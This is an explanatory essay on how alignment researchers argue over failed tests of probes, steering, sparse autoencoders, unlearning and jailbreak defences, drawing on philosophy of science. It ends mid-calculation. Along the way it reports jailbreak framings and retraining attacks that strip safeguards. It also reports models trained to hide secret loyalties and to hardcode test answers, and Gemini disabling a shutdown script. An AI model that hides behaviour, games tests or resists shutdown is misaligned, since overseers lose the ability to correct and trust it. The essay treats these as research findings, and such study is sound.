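# The "you applied it wrong" objection to negative results in alignment research

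## Background: four kinds of technique and what it means for one to fail

Alignment research develops methods for making AI systems behave as people intend, and tests whether those methods work. When a method does badly in a test, its inventors or supporters often answer that the testers used it wrongly. A typical exchange concerned sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool for analysing the inner workings of a language model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared a dozen ways of controlling what a model writes and found that sparse autoencoders worked poorly and plain written instructions worked far better. A few months later, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*.

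If the field wrongly accepts a finding that a technique failed, it abandons a technique that could have made AI systems safer. People go on relying on a technique that does not work if the field wrongly dismisses such a finding.

A *negative result* is a finding that a technique failed to do what people claimed for it, or did no better than something simpler. The *implementation objection* is the reply that the testers got this result because they applied the technique wrongly. It usually comes from *proponents*, who invented the technique or have argued publicly that it works. *Critics* are those who report or defend the negative result. Such disputes have arisen over probing, steering, unlearning and defences against jailbreaks, and they are hard to judge without knowing roughly what applying each technique involves.

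### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google that many of these studies use, has 26 layers in its 2-billion-parameter version and 42 in its 9-billion version. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each token. A ten-token prompt yields 260 lists in the smaller Gemma model. Anthropic's *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* points out that these numbers have no obvious meaning. Most techniques work on the *residual stream*, the running list that each layer receives from the previous one, modifies and passes on.

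A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect some property of the text, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. They collect example prompts, label each one harmful or harmless, run them all through the model, save the activations at one layer, and fit a set of weights that separates the two groups. In the simplest version, the linear probe, the verdict is a weighted sum passed through a threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

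$$\text{flag the prompt if}\quad \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j + b\Big) > \tau$$

Here $x_j$ is the list of activations for the $j$-th of $n$ tokens, $w$ holds the learned weights, $b$ is a learned constant, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is the threshold. For example, suppose there is one token with activations (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (1, 0.5, 2) and $b = -1$. The weighted sum is 2.5, adding $b$ gives 1.5, and the sigmoid turns that into about 0.82. The probe flags the prompt if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.9.

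Probes take little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. Google DeepMind, where Kramár and colleagues work, now uses probes against cyber misuse in versions of Gemini that the public uses.

### Steering and sparse autoencoders

A probe leaves the model's output alone. *Steering* changes it, by altering activations while the model runs and leaving its weights as they were. The usual operation is an addition:

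$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Steering changes a model's activations at some layer from $h$ to $h + \alpha v$, where the *steering vector* $v$ is a direction that stands for a concept or trait and $\alpha$ is the strength. A common way to get $v$ is to contrast two sets of texts. *Persona vectors* (2025), from Anthropic, took a model's average activations when it flattered users and subtracted its average activations when it did not. Adding the resulting vector back in made the model flatter people. Subtracting a trait's vector from the activations of a model that had picked up the trait in training reduced the trait, but it also made the model less capable, which is a common side effect of steering.

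*Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) offer another source of steering vectors. The difficulty they address is that any one list of activations mixes many concepts together. An SAE is a separate, shallow network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i, \quad \text{with nearly all } a_i = 0$$

Each $d_i$ is a *feature*, and $a_i$ measures how active that feature is. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) is a free collection of more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2, with over 30 million features in total. DeepMind illustrated why a few features should be enough for any one input: a model needs the concept of relativity for a question about Einstein and the concept of eggs for one about omelettes, but probably never needs relativity for omelettes. The company released a successor, *Gemma Scope 2*, in 2025, so SAEs remain in use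 for safety research regardless of the dispute over steering.

To steer with an SAE, a researcher picks a feature and turns it up, in effect using $d_i$ as the steering vector. Anthropic did this with a feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and its model Claude, when asked about its physical form, answered that it was the bridge. But SAE training doesn't specify which features to find, so people label them afterwards, usually from the texts on which each is most active. A label that fits those texts may poorly describe the effect of turning the feature up.

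Arad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 with two different features as it continued the words "She saw a". With a feature for "hair" at low strength, the model wrote about a woman in the distance, as if it had not been steered. At a well-chosen strength, it described a girl whose hair was a mess, in decent English. At high strength, it wrote "hair" over and over. A feature for "primary" had no visible effect at low or medium strength, and at high strength it produced "school school school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A tester who happened to pick the second feature would get nothing useful at any strength.

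### Unlearning and jailbreak defences

*Unlearning* is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the aim as removing a target's influence while preserving the model's other capabilities. The implementer therefore needs a *forget set* of texts that contain the unwanted knowledge and a *retain set* of texts on which the model should behave as before. One family of methods pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards random noise while keeping its performance on the retain set steady.

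If the unwanted knowledge concerns biological weapons, a common test is WMDP, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions on which blind guessing scores about 25%. Unlearning looks successful if a model that used to do well drops to about that level and can still explain ordinary biology. However, a low score doesn't show whether the method tried to remove the knowledge or only suppressed its effect on behaviour, a distinction drawn in *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025). Testers can try to bring the knowledge back, but this can make successful unlearning look like failure. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that some recovery tests supply so much new information that they re-teach the model what it had lost.

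A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse, for instance by presenting a request for malware as a chapter of a thriller. Developers defend against jailbreaks by training the model to refuse more reliably or by adding a monitor. The monitor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) consists partly of linear probes, which score the text token by token as the model writes. The system averages the scores of neighbouring tokens so that a single odd score does not cause it to flag a harmless answer. If a developer has published the model's weights, an attacker can also retrain the model until it stops refusing.

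No defence stops every attack, so a claim about a defence needs a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker knows and can do. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) compares this to the TL-15 rating for safes. The rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so a break-in that takes an hour does not contradict it.

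### What an implementer has to choose

Each of these techniques can be carried out in more than one way. Researchers make several decisions when they apply one and more when they test it. Anyone raising an implementation objection has to find fault with at least one of those decisions.

| Technique | Choices in applying it | Choices in testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | layer; training examples and the instructions behind them; random seed; how to combine the scores of many tokens | threshold; test prompts; measure |
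| Steering | layer; token positions; strength; contrasting examples; whether to rescale the vector | prompts; who or what rates the text; whether loss of fluency counts |
| Steering with an SAE | all of the above, plus which SAE, which feature and whose label | as for steering |
| Unlearning | forget set; retain set; training method and its settings; checkpoint | question format; how hard to try to recover the knowledge |
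| Jailbreak defences | training examples; threshold; checkpoint | threat model; attack settings; number of attempts |

Some of these are *hyperparameters*, settings chosen by the implementer rather than learned in training. Searching for good values is called *tuning*. The honest way to tune is to choose values on one set of examples and report results on another. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept on ten instructions, picked the best strength using five of them and scored it on the other five. Tuning can take a lot of computation. According to *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), steering is so sensitive to strength that finding the best value has traditionally meant generating full texts at every candidate setting, and a single fixed strength often works badly for some prompts.

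A tester also can't copy a strength from another paper. *Steering Awareness* (2025) leaves its vectors at the lengths computed from the data, whereas *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) first rescales the vectors within a layer to a common length, so the same $\alpha$ means different things in the two studies. Even within one study, the typical length of residual stream activations changes with depth. Adding a vector of length 5 is a large change where activations have a typical length of 10, but a small one where they have a typical length of 100.

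The choice of data can affect a technique's results more than anything in its formula. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, built deception probes from pairs of instructions, one honest and one deceptive, and found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance.

Two careful testers can also disagree about whether a probe works because they use different measures. Many probe studies report AUC, a score for how well a classifier separates two groups, with 0.5 for random output and 1.0 for perfect separation. As Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* explains, AUC does not depend on the threshold, the cutoff above which the classifier flags an input. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUC when the researchers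 moved them from a base model to its successors. Yet a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and on a fresh set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. A tester could report success from the AUC even though another would find the false alarms a nuisance.

A test result can also depend on which *checkpoint* the tester used. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and developers often release several under nearly the same name. The developers of Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), a method for making unlearning survive later retraining, released a checkpoint with bioweapons knowledge supposedly unlearned. They then discovered that the retain set had accidentally included biology texts, and released a second checkpoint. Qi and colleagues tested both and got different results, so a verdict on TAR is of little use without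 the version number. On the first, putting the questions into the model's usual chat format raised accuracy on the biosecurity questions from about 25% to above 45%. The second showed no such jump, but it often answered innocent questions like "What is microbiology?" with gibberish.

### Doing nothing, losing and breaking

Critics use the word "failed" for at least three findings, and the implementation objection has different work to do against each.

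A technique may have no detectable effect. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect deceptive answers. The probes did no better than chance on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion parameters and more than 90% on reasoning models of that size. Accuracy also varied by layer, from close to 50% in early layers to a peak in the middle ones. A tester who looked only at an early layer would have wrongly reported that probes cannot detect deception in the larger models. The failure on the smallest model, though, may well be due to the model itself, whose activations perhaps carry no signal of deception. Both failures produce accuracy of roughly 50%, so a tester cannot tell from that number alone which one has occurred.

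A method can also score near zero whether or not it changed the text. The AxBench judge, a language model, gives each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, answering the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. One method, which learns a steering vector directly from example responses, averaged 0.026. It may have left the text unchanged or ruined it, and these two problems would need opposite fixes.

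A technique may also work and still lose to a *baseline*, the simpler or standard method it is compared against. In AxBench, for example, SAE steering had a small effect, averaging 0.165, while prompting averaged 0.894. A *rescue*, a specific change to the implementation that is said to reverse the result, then has to close that gap, not just show some effect. Proponents can also argue that the comparison unfairly favored the baseline. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) do some of both in *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a "partial rebuttal". They remark that prompting can seem an unfair rival when the model was trained to follow prompts, but even their improved SAE steering still did worse than prompting.

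In the remaining kind of failure, a technique passes its original test but fails when someone changes a detail. Qi and colleagues examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise, which aims to keep a model refusing harmful questions even after an attacker retrains it. The developers' code for RepNoise fed the attacker's training examples to the model in a fixed order, so every run of the attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues kept the checkpoint, code and settings, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the attack settings, the worst of the five runs left the defended model about as harmful as one with no defence. They also reran three of TAR's original attacks with different random seeds. Each attack recovered more than 60% accuracy on the biosecurity questions at least once, whereas TAR's developers had reported that two failed completely and one partly succeeded.

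In cases like this, the critics are the first to allege bad implementation. They argue that the developers ran the *attack* badly and so mistook its failure for evidence of a strong defence. The developers can still reply that the new attack falls outside their threat model, but that reply is hard to sustain when the only change is the order of the training examples.

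## The objection as an argument, premise by premise

"You applied it wrong" is short for a longer argument. Suppose a company claims that its probe catches requests for help with fraud better than a keyword filter does. An outside team tries both on 100 such requests, with each set to raise the same number of false alarms. The filter catches 60 and the probe catches 40. The company replies that the team read the activations at layer 5 when it should have used layer 20. For that reply to clear the probe, five things must be true:

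1. The team departed from the correct way of applying the probe.
2. That departure caused the failure.
3. A correct application exists and succeeds.
4. Its success supports the same claim that the team tested.
5. The people meant to use the probe could apply it correctly.

Together, these premises imply that the result does not count against the probe. Showing only that the team made a mistake is not enough to establish this. Discarding a bad test also leaves the probe untested, which makes it a poor safeguard.

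Evaluators of social programmes have a similar debate. The chapter *Essence of Program Theory* separates implementation failure (not done right) from theory failure (done right, but still did not work). In its example, a policy of giving out apples seems to have no effect, perhaps because people never ate the apples they received, or because the apples were unripe. Vital City's *The Titanium Law of Evaluation* says that evaluators often blame a programme's design when the fault was careless delivery. So the objection is sometimes right, and critics can't dismiss it as an excuse just because a proponent makes it.

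### The fault, its effect and the cure

The best support for the first premise is a document that existed before the test, such as the developers' instructions or their code. If the team used layer 5 when the company's manual specified layer 20, the team made a mistake. The premise is false if the manual specified layer 5, or if the company had used layer 5 in its own successful tests. The premise is harder to judge when the technique has no manual, because the only sign that somebody applied it correctly may be that it worked. Sociologists of science call this circularity the experimenters' regress.

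Even with a manual, people can disagree about what following it means. Rhoads, Montrosse-Moorhead and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Fidelity*, argue that evaluators measure fidelity badly because they overlook competing conceptions of it. IDinsight's *Fidelity to design vs. fidelity to best practice* names two in its title. In the fraud case, a team that copies the manual's settings onto a new model follows the design, but a good practitioner might have searched for new settings, which would depart from it. An objector who can switch between these standards can fault a team for either choice.

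Often nobody can check this premise, because the study never recorded what its authors did. According to IDinsight's chief technical and learning officer, only 12–13% of evaluations of education programmes include any data on implementation. Alignment papers may have a milder form of the problem, though one missing layer number is enough to make the premise uncheckable. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) scored eight influential papers on several research practices. The papers did consistently worse on full reporting than on keeping claims in proportion to evidence, but eight papers are too few to describe the field.

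To show that the departure caused the failure, someone has to correct it, change nothing else and rerun the test. If the probe now catches 75 requests, the company was right about the layer. If it still catches 40, the layer alone doesn't explain the result. If it catches 50, the layer explains half of the probe's shortfall against the filter's 60.

Something close to that last case has happened. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found in 2025 that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. They suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little text from the model's side of conversations, so they trained them further on chat data. This closed only about half the gap, so the fault they suspected was real but accounted for only part of the failure.

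Reruns can mislead in two ways. A test may have two faults that would each ruin it, so correcting only one changes nothing. A proponent may also change the layer, the training examples and the measure all at once and report success. That would be good evidence that the technique can work, but not that the choice of layer caused the original failure. *Essence of Program Theory* recommends working out which steps must happen between the intervention and its intended outcome, then measuring them. For the apples, that means checking whether anyone ate them. For steering, it could mean checking whether the chosen concept appears in the text before testing whether the model has become safer.

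Only a working repair directly supports the claim that a correct application exists. Refuting the claim is harder, since there is always another setting to try. Smith and colleagues admit that it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues". Critics can, however, try several different repairs. Smith's team also retrained SAEs from scratch and reset some of their features before further training, and found little difference between these variants. A proponent who then suggests another repair should give a reason to expect it to do better, though the team conceded that its test may have been too noisy to detect small improvements.

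### The claim and the users

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) defend SAEs by dividing their uses into two groups. In one, the researcher names a concept beforehand and wants to detect it or steer with it. In the other, the researcher doesn't know which concept matters and wants to find out, for instance what makes people click on a headline. Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results come from tasks of the first kind and that SAEs are especially good at the second. This may well be true, but it doesn't refute the negative results. They grant that SAEs may be less effective on known concepts, and defend their use for discovering unknown ones.

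An objector can support the fourth premise by quoting the original claim and showing that the rescue meets it against the same baseline and by the same measure. A critic can refute the premise by showing that the claim, the baseline or the measure has changed.

Objectors defend the premise about users less often than any other premise. People who write rebuttals are usually experts in the technique, so their success with it is weak evidence about how anyone else would do. To support the premise, they would have to give their instructions to the intended users and observe the results.

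In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a test of roughly this kind, with an AI agent as the user. They trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and to avoid confessing them. The agent had to work out what each model was hiding, and with ordinary chat alone it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. One extra tool let the agent give the model raw text to continue outside the usual chat format, where a model may reveal things it hides in conversation. When the agent had to operate this tool itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two thirds of the runs it never used the tool. When a second model instead wrote a varied set of inputs for the tool, ran them all and gave the agent the results, the agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs.

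The technique could expose hidden behaviours all along, so anyone who had blamed the agent's poor use of it would have been right. But it was useless to that agent until somebody built the missing part. The agent failed differently with SAEs, by not following up a useful clue. On a model that cheats at programming problems by hardcoding the answers to test cases, the SAEs surfaced features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of supporting software may matter less as agents become more capable, so these results reflect the abilities of one agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, more than the quality of the tools.

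### Kinds of fault

Objectors allege at least seven kinds of fault, which differ in what a successful correction would prove. The table gives an invented example of each for the fraud probe.

| Alleged fault | What the company says | What a successful correction would support |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | "Your code gave each prompt the label of the next one." | The original claim |
| Poor tuning | "You tried one learning rate, and it was far too high." | The original claim |
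| Wrong component | "You used layer 5. Use layer 20." | The original claim |
| Wrong training data | "You trained it on fake invoices and tested it on romance scams." | The original claim, if users can get the right data |
| Wrong measure | "You counted catches at one threshold. Compare AUC." | The claim that the probe ranks requests well |
| Wrong threat model | "You wrote the requests in code. We meant users who write plainly." | A claim about users who hide nothing |
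| Wrong task | "The probe is for studying how the model represents money." | A different claim |

Bugs, poor tuning and wrong components are matters of skill. The company and the team still disagree only about whether the probe catches more fraud requests than the filter. A corrected run on the same 100 requests can settle that. A bug is the easiest to judge, because the team would agree that its labels were wrong. Tuning and the choice of layer can depend on knowledge that the inventors never wrote down.

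If the company objects that the probe was tested on the wrong task, rerunning the test can't help. The probe might be superb for studying how a model represents money, but it still caught only 40 fraud requests while the filter caught 60. The company should then withdraw its claim about fraud, unless it never made one, in which case the critics have refuted something nobody said. Readers can check whether the company made the claim by reading what it wrote before the test.

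A complaint about training data is partly about the team's skill and partly about what the technique requires. If the probe needs 50,000 labelled examples of every type of fraud, the claim that it works has to be limited to people who have those examples. A complaint about the measure is fair if the team's measure doesn't match the purpose of the technique. Here the measure does match, because a bank that wants to stop fraud cares how many fraudulent requests it catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms, and a good AUC doesn't guarantee that. A complaint about the threat model is fair if the company said from the start that the probe was for users who write plainly, because the team then tested something outside the claim. If the company said so only after the negative result, it has narrowed its claim.

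### Telling a sound objection from an excuse

Timing matters for the other kinds of fault too. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, the philosopher Lakatos (1973) accused Marxists of protecting their theory with explanations "cooked up after the event". He didn't think scientists should drop a theory at the first contrary fact, and observed that good scientists normally don't. When a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian may suppose that an unknown planet is pulling on it. That too is an explanation after the event, but the astronomer can calculate where the unknown planet must be, and others can look there. An objection raised after a failure can earn the same respect by predicting something nobody has yet checked.

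The objection is checkable only if it names a specific fault. An afternoon's work could refute "You used layer 5, and at layer 20 the probe will catch at least 60 of the 100," but "The technique takes experience" is compatible with any result. A proponent who can't describe a rerun that would make them drop the objection has not yet made a checkable one.

The rescue should then work on fresh cases, because a long enough search will find a setting that looks good by luck. If each of 20 useless settings has an independent 5% chance of seeming to work, the chance that at least one does is

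$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

AuditBench shows why readers should ask which cases were not used to develop the tools. It set aside 12 of its models for development. In one showcase result, SAEs helped the agent detect a hidden hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16, but that behaviour, trained in the same way, was in the development set. In another, a tool that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation exposed a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. This result is better evidence because the behaviour was not in the development set.

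New cases should also differ in type from the old ones. The improved text-completion tool did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, with success rates above 80%. On models that had learned from example conversations and had undergone the stronger training against confessing, no tool raised the agent's success by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark with only one type of model could create false confidence. A rescue that works on only one type could do the same.

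A rescue also takes labels, computing and expertise. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends starting with the simplest methods that use the fewest resources. The team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Methods that examine a model's internals take a lot of resources on such a large model, so the researchers read its written reasoning and tested their guesses by changing the prompt. Gemini was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown came first. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, it always complied, and the team stopped there. A rescue that takes a specialist a month has to beat what a non-specialist can do with a prompt, and it should also beat a baseline that has had a month's work. If the fraud probe reaches 62 after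 weeks of tuning, the filter's owner could fairly ask for a few weeks to improve the list of keywords.

Lastly, one can ask whether the objector would have complained about a positive result. If the probe had caught 90 requests at layer 5, the company would hardly have complained that the team used the wrong layer. Its website may even promote other studies that used layer 5. But one-sided scrutiny doesn't make an objection false. Smith and colleagues say that they looked into their SAEs' training data after getting disappointing results, and they might never have looked if the SAEs had performed well, yet the fault they found was real. One-sided scrutiny is a reason to demand a rerun before believing the objection, but the result of a good rerun outweighs any doubts about the objector.

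### Difficulty of use as a defect

Some critics would accept everything the company says about layer 20 and still count the episode against the probe. They argue that a technique that works only in its inventors' hands has already failed as a safety tool. This argument has a long history in computer security. In 1999 Whitten and Tygar, in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, gave people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a message with PGP 5.0, a program for securing email. According to Sheng and colleagues, who later tested a newer version, only 4 of the 12 participants managed it, and a quarter accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted, so it could be read without breaking the encryption. Whitten and Tygar concluded that the program was not usable enough to give most people effective security. Years later, SC Magazine's *Modern PGP is unusable according to academic study* reported that one of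 ten pairs of people managed to communicate securely in a test of a more modern PGP tool.

Most users of alignment techniques are engineers, but engineers also make mistakes with tools that are hard to use. Green and Smith, in *Developers are Not the Enemy!*, call for security tools that are easier for programmers too. Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues note that programmers who work with hard-to-use cryptographic tools are especially likely to write code that runs correctly but is insecure. Such code is the more worrying parallel, because a probe trained on the wrong layer still gives every prompt a score between 0 and 1, and the score doesn't look wrong. A company's safety team that makes this mistake may believe for months that it has a working monitor.

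Establishing the first premise of the implementation objection also gives critics some evidence against the last. Proponents have to show that the testers got the technique wrong, but the testers are often researchers with plenty of time and a good knowledge of the field. The more natural their mistake, the more likely it is that the intended users would make it too.

The usual reply is that young techniques need skilled users at first. Lakatos urged scientists to treat new research programmes leniently, since they may take decades to start producing results. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, recalls that people once mocked neural networks as a dead end, and he prefers to judge a field claim by claim instead of dismissing it whole. He also admits that he can't point to a case in which interpretability made AI safer. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in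 *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, are no longer willing to wait, and say that years of trying to reverse-engineer models have failed to provide insight into how the models behave.

The example of neural networks is weaker evidence than it seems, because people remember the apparent dead ends that later worked and forget the rest. The reply is still right about many techniques, and how much the difficulty matters depends largely on who has to overcome it. Everyone who used PGP had to learn to use it, whereas a probe inside Gemini needs only a few specialists at Google DeepMind to build and maintain it, and the people who chat with the model need no skill. "Only its inventors can operate it" may therefore be a tolerable weakness if the inventors work at the company that will run the technique, but it's a serious one if hundreds of developers are supposed to adopt the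 technique from a paper.

A technique can also become easier to apply. The agent in AuditBench used the text-completion tool badly until the researchers built the missing skill into the tool. Proponents who rescue a technique from a failed result can likewise turn their fix into a default setting or instructions that an outsider can follow. Patience seems reasonable if each dispute leaves the technique easier to apply, but the critics' complaint gets stronger if the inventors have to step in after each new failure.

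*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests limiting patience in one's own research by setting a deadline in advance. Its authors aim to learn within two weeks whether a direction shows promise. For open-ended exploration not yet proven on any concrete task, they advise extending the deadline at most once. They acknowledge that such deadlines may make the field miss some breakthroughs, and that some kinds of research need longer ones. A deadline for funding a technique can also be longer than a deadline for relying on it. The company could reasonably spend another year on its fraud probe, provided it keeps the keyword filter running in the meantime.

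## How much blame a failed trial puts on the method

The company and the outside team may never agree about layer 5, but a bank that wants to stop fraud still has to decide what to conclude from the test, in which the probe caught 40 requests and the filter caught 60. The bank would be rash either to write off the probe after one test by outsiders or to ignore the test because outsiders ran it. How far it should change its mind depends on how likely the outsiders were to implement the probe correctly, and philosophers and sociologists of science have long argued about whether anyone can know that.

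### One failure, several suspects

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher who wrote around the turn of the twentieth century, argued that nobody can test a hypothesis by itself. To get a prediction out of it, a physicist must add other assumptions, including some about how the measuring instruments behave. If the prediction fails, at least one item in the bundle is false, but the physicist can't tell from the failure which one it is. The philosopher Gillies puts the argument as a piece of simple logic, and for the fraud probe it looks like this:

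$$\text{if } H \text{ and } A, \text{ then success;}\quad \text{no success;}\quad \text{so not both } H \text{ and } A$$

$H$ is the claim that the method works when someone applies it competently, and $A$ is the assumption that the team's implementation was adequate. The company gives up $A$ and the critics give up $H$, and both responses are logically consistent with the failed trial.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* retells Duhem's own example, an experiment on light. Newton's followers held that light is a stream of particles, and their theory implied that it travels faster in water than in air. The physicist Foucault found the opposite. Duhem argued that this showed only that some part of Newton's system of optics was wrong, and that physicists who cared enough could have kept the particles and changed another part.

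The American philosopher Quine later went further, saying that people can hold on to any belief "come what may" if they change enough of their other beliefs. Larry Laudan replied that people are able to do this, but nobody has shown that it is always reasonable. The encyclopedia objects that Quine thought standards of reasonableness were themselves open to revision. Laudan's distinction is still useful in a dispute about a probe, because the company can always blame the implementation but may not have a reason to. *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020) similarly separates the logical puzzle from the one that scientists solve every day, in which they have extra information that justifies suspecting one assumption more than another. A log showing that the team tried layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 would be information of that kind.

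### The experimenters' regress

If $A$ might be false, the natural response is to check it. The sociologist Harry Collins came to doubt that scientists can always do so. In the early 1970s he interviewed people who were building a new type of laser. He told Jomisko in *Harry's Code* (2013) that written instructions weren't enough, and that the only builders who succeeded had spent time with somebody who already had a working machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, even Harrison, an experienced builder with excellent contacts, had great difficulty until he found the errors in his apparatus. "You built it wrong" was a good explanation for a laser that didn't work, and everyone could see when the builder had fixed it, because a working laser's beam made concrete smoke.

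Collins then turned to gravitational waves, the faint ripples that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland claimed to have detected them as vibrations in a large aluminium bar, at a rate about a thousand times higher than physicists expected. Six other groups looked and found nothing. Collins realised that he couldn't tell whose detector worked, because neither he nor the physicists knew whether a working detector should detect anything.

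Collins called the problem the experimenters' regress. A good gravitational-wave detector is one that gives the correct result, but the correct result depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth, and physicists need a good detector to find that out. Collins (1975), in *The Seven Sexes*, had already described the implementation objection in disputes over aluminium-bar detectors. When others fail to repeat a finding, the scientist who reported it will say that the others did the experiment badly. The scientist can go on saying so almost indefinitely, because the only direct measure of skill is getting the right result.

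Physicists did form opinions about who was competent. The reasons they gave Collins included an experimenter's personality, the size and prestige of the university, past failures and nationality. He inferred that no scientific criteria were available. Feiten objects in a seminar handout, *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, that people can use unscientific criteria even when scientific ones exist, which seems right. For example, a researcher might trust a famous laboratory's negative result without reading the code, even if the code could be checked.

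Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, thinks the physicists had good scientific criteria and used them. His main example is calibration, which means testing an instrument on something already known. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (2002) illustrates it with a new spectrometer, an instrument that separates light into its wavelengths. If the spectrometer reproduces the well-known lines of hydrogen, people have reason to trust its readings of an unfamiliar substance.

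Weber's critics similarly fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and found that they could pick them up. Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Experiment in Physics*, which Franklin co-wrote, lists other checks. The critics exchanged data and programs. They also ran Weber's preferred analysis on their own data, in case their analysis was hiding the signal, and still saw nothing. Weber admitted that a programming error had produced false coincidences between his two detectors, and he also once reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart.

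Collins replied that the argument from calibration works only if the known signal resembles the unknown one, and in a real controversy people can also dispute the resemblance. Weber's critics calibrated with electrostatic pulses, which push on one end of a bar, whereas a gravitational wave would act on all of it. Because of this difference, one physicist tried calibrating with a small rotating bar, whose gravity pulled on the detector. In a later summary of his *Changing Order* (1985), Collins remarks that Weber could have held out longer by rejecting the electrostatic calibration. He adds that he never claimed Weber's critics behaved irrationally.

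Franklin also concedes that the gravitational-wave case is unusual, because in most physics experiments nobody doubts that the known signal is a fair substitute, so he and Collins are closer than their exchange suggests. Franklin has the better argument about Weber, since defending the detections would mean believing that real waves differ from every test pulse in exactly the way that makes them visible to the detector that did worse on the pulses. Yet Collins is right that calibration rests on a judgement of similarity. Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, accepts this but not the regress, since scientists can adopt such a judgement tentatively and revise it if later results go against it. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, finds calibration and measurement closely entangled at the collider, but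 even there he doesn't think the circle is vicious.

Some alignment techniques have an obvious sign of success, like the smoking concrete that shows a laser works. When Anthropic amplified one feature and its model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge, anyone could see that something had worked without a theory of steering. A probe for secret deception in a model never caught deceiving has no such sign, much like Weber's gravitational-wave bar. The tester can still try the probe on a known case, called a positive control, but the result will persuade a proponent only if the proponent agrees that the known case is similar enough to the disputed one. For the fraud probe, detecting whether a prompt is in French would show that the code runs, but detecting last year's confirmed frauds would be much better evidence that the probe can detect fraud.

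The dispute over Weber's detections ended around 1975, though not for Weber. In *Son of Seven Sexes*, Collins (1981) describes how early critics conceded that they might have found nothing because they lacked skill. The physicist Richard Garwin then published a flat rejection, and others followed. A critic's letter in Physics Today, *Detection of gravity waves challenged*, said that Weber's group had published "no credible evidence at all" for its claim. Physicists later detected gravitational waves with much more sensitive instruments and announced it in 2016. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2016) observes that from then on they could judge an experiment's competence by its outcome, as laser builders had always done. But the discovery didn't vindicate Weber's detections. Likewise, if a much-improved fraud probe works ten years from now, the company's claim about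 the present one may still have been false.

### Putting numbers on the blame

Probability theory can divide the blame without first settling who is right. Suppose the bank initially gives $H$ a probability of 0.6. If the method works and the implementation is adequate, the trial still has a 0.1 chance of failing through bad luck. If the method works but the implementation is inadequate, the chance of failure is 0.9. If the method doesn't work, the chance is 0.95 regardless of the implementation. These numbers are invented, but the pattern they produce is general.

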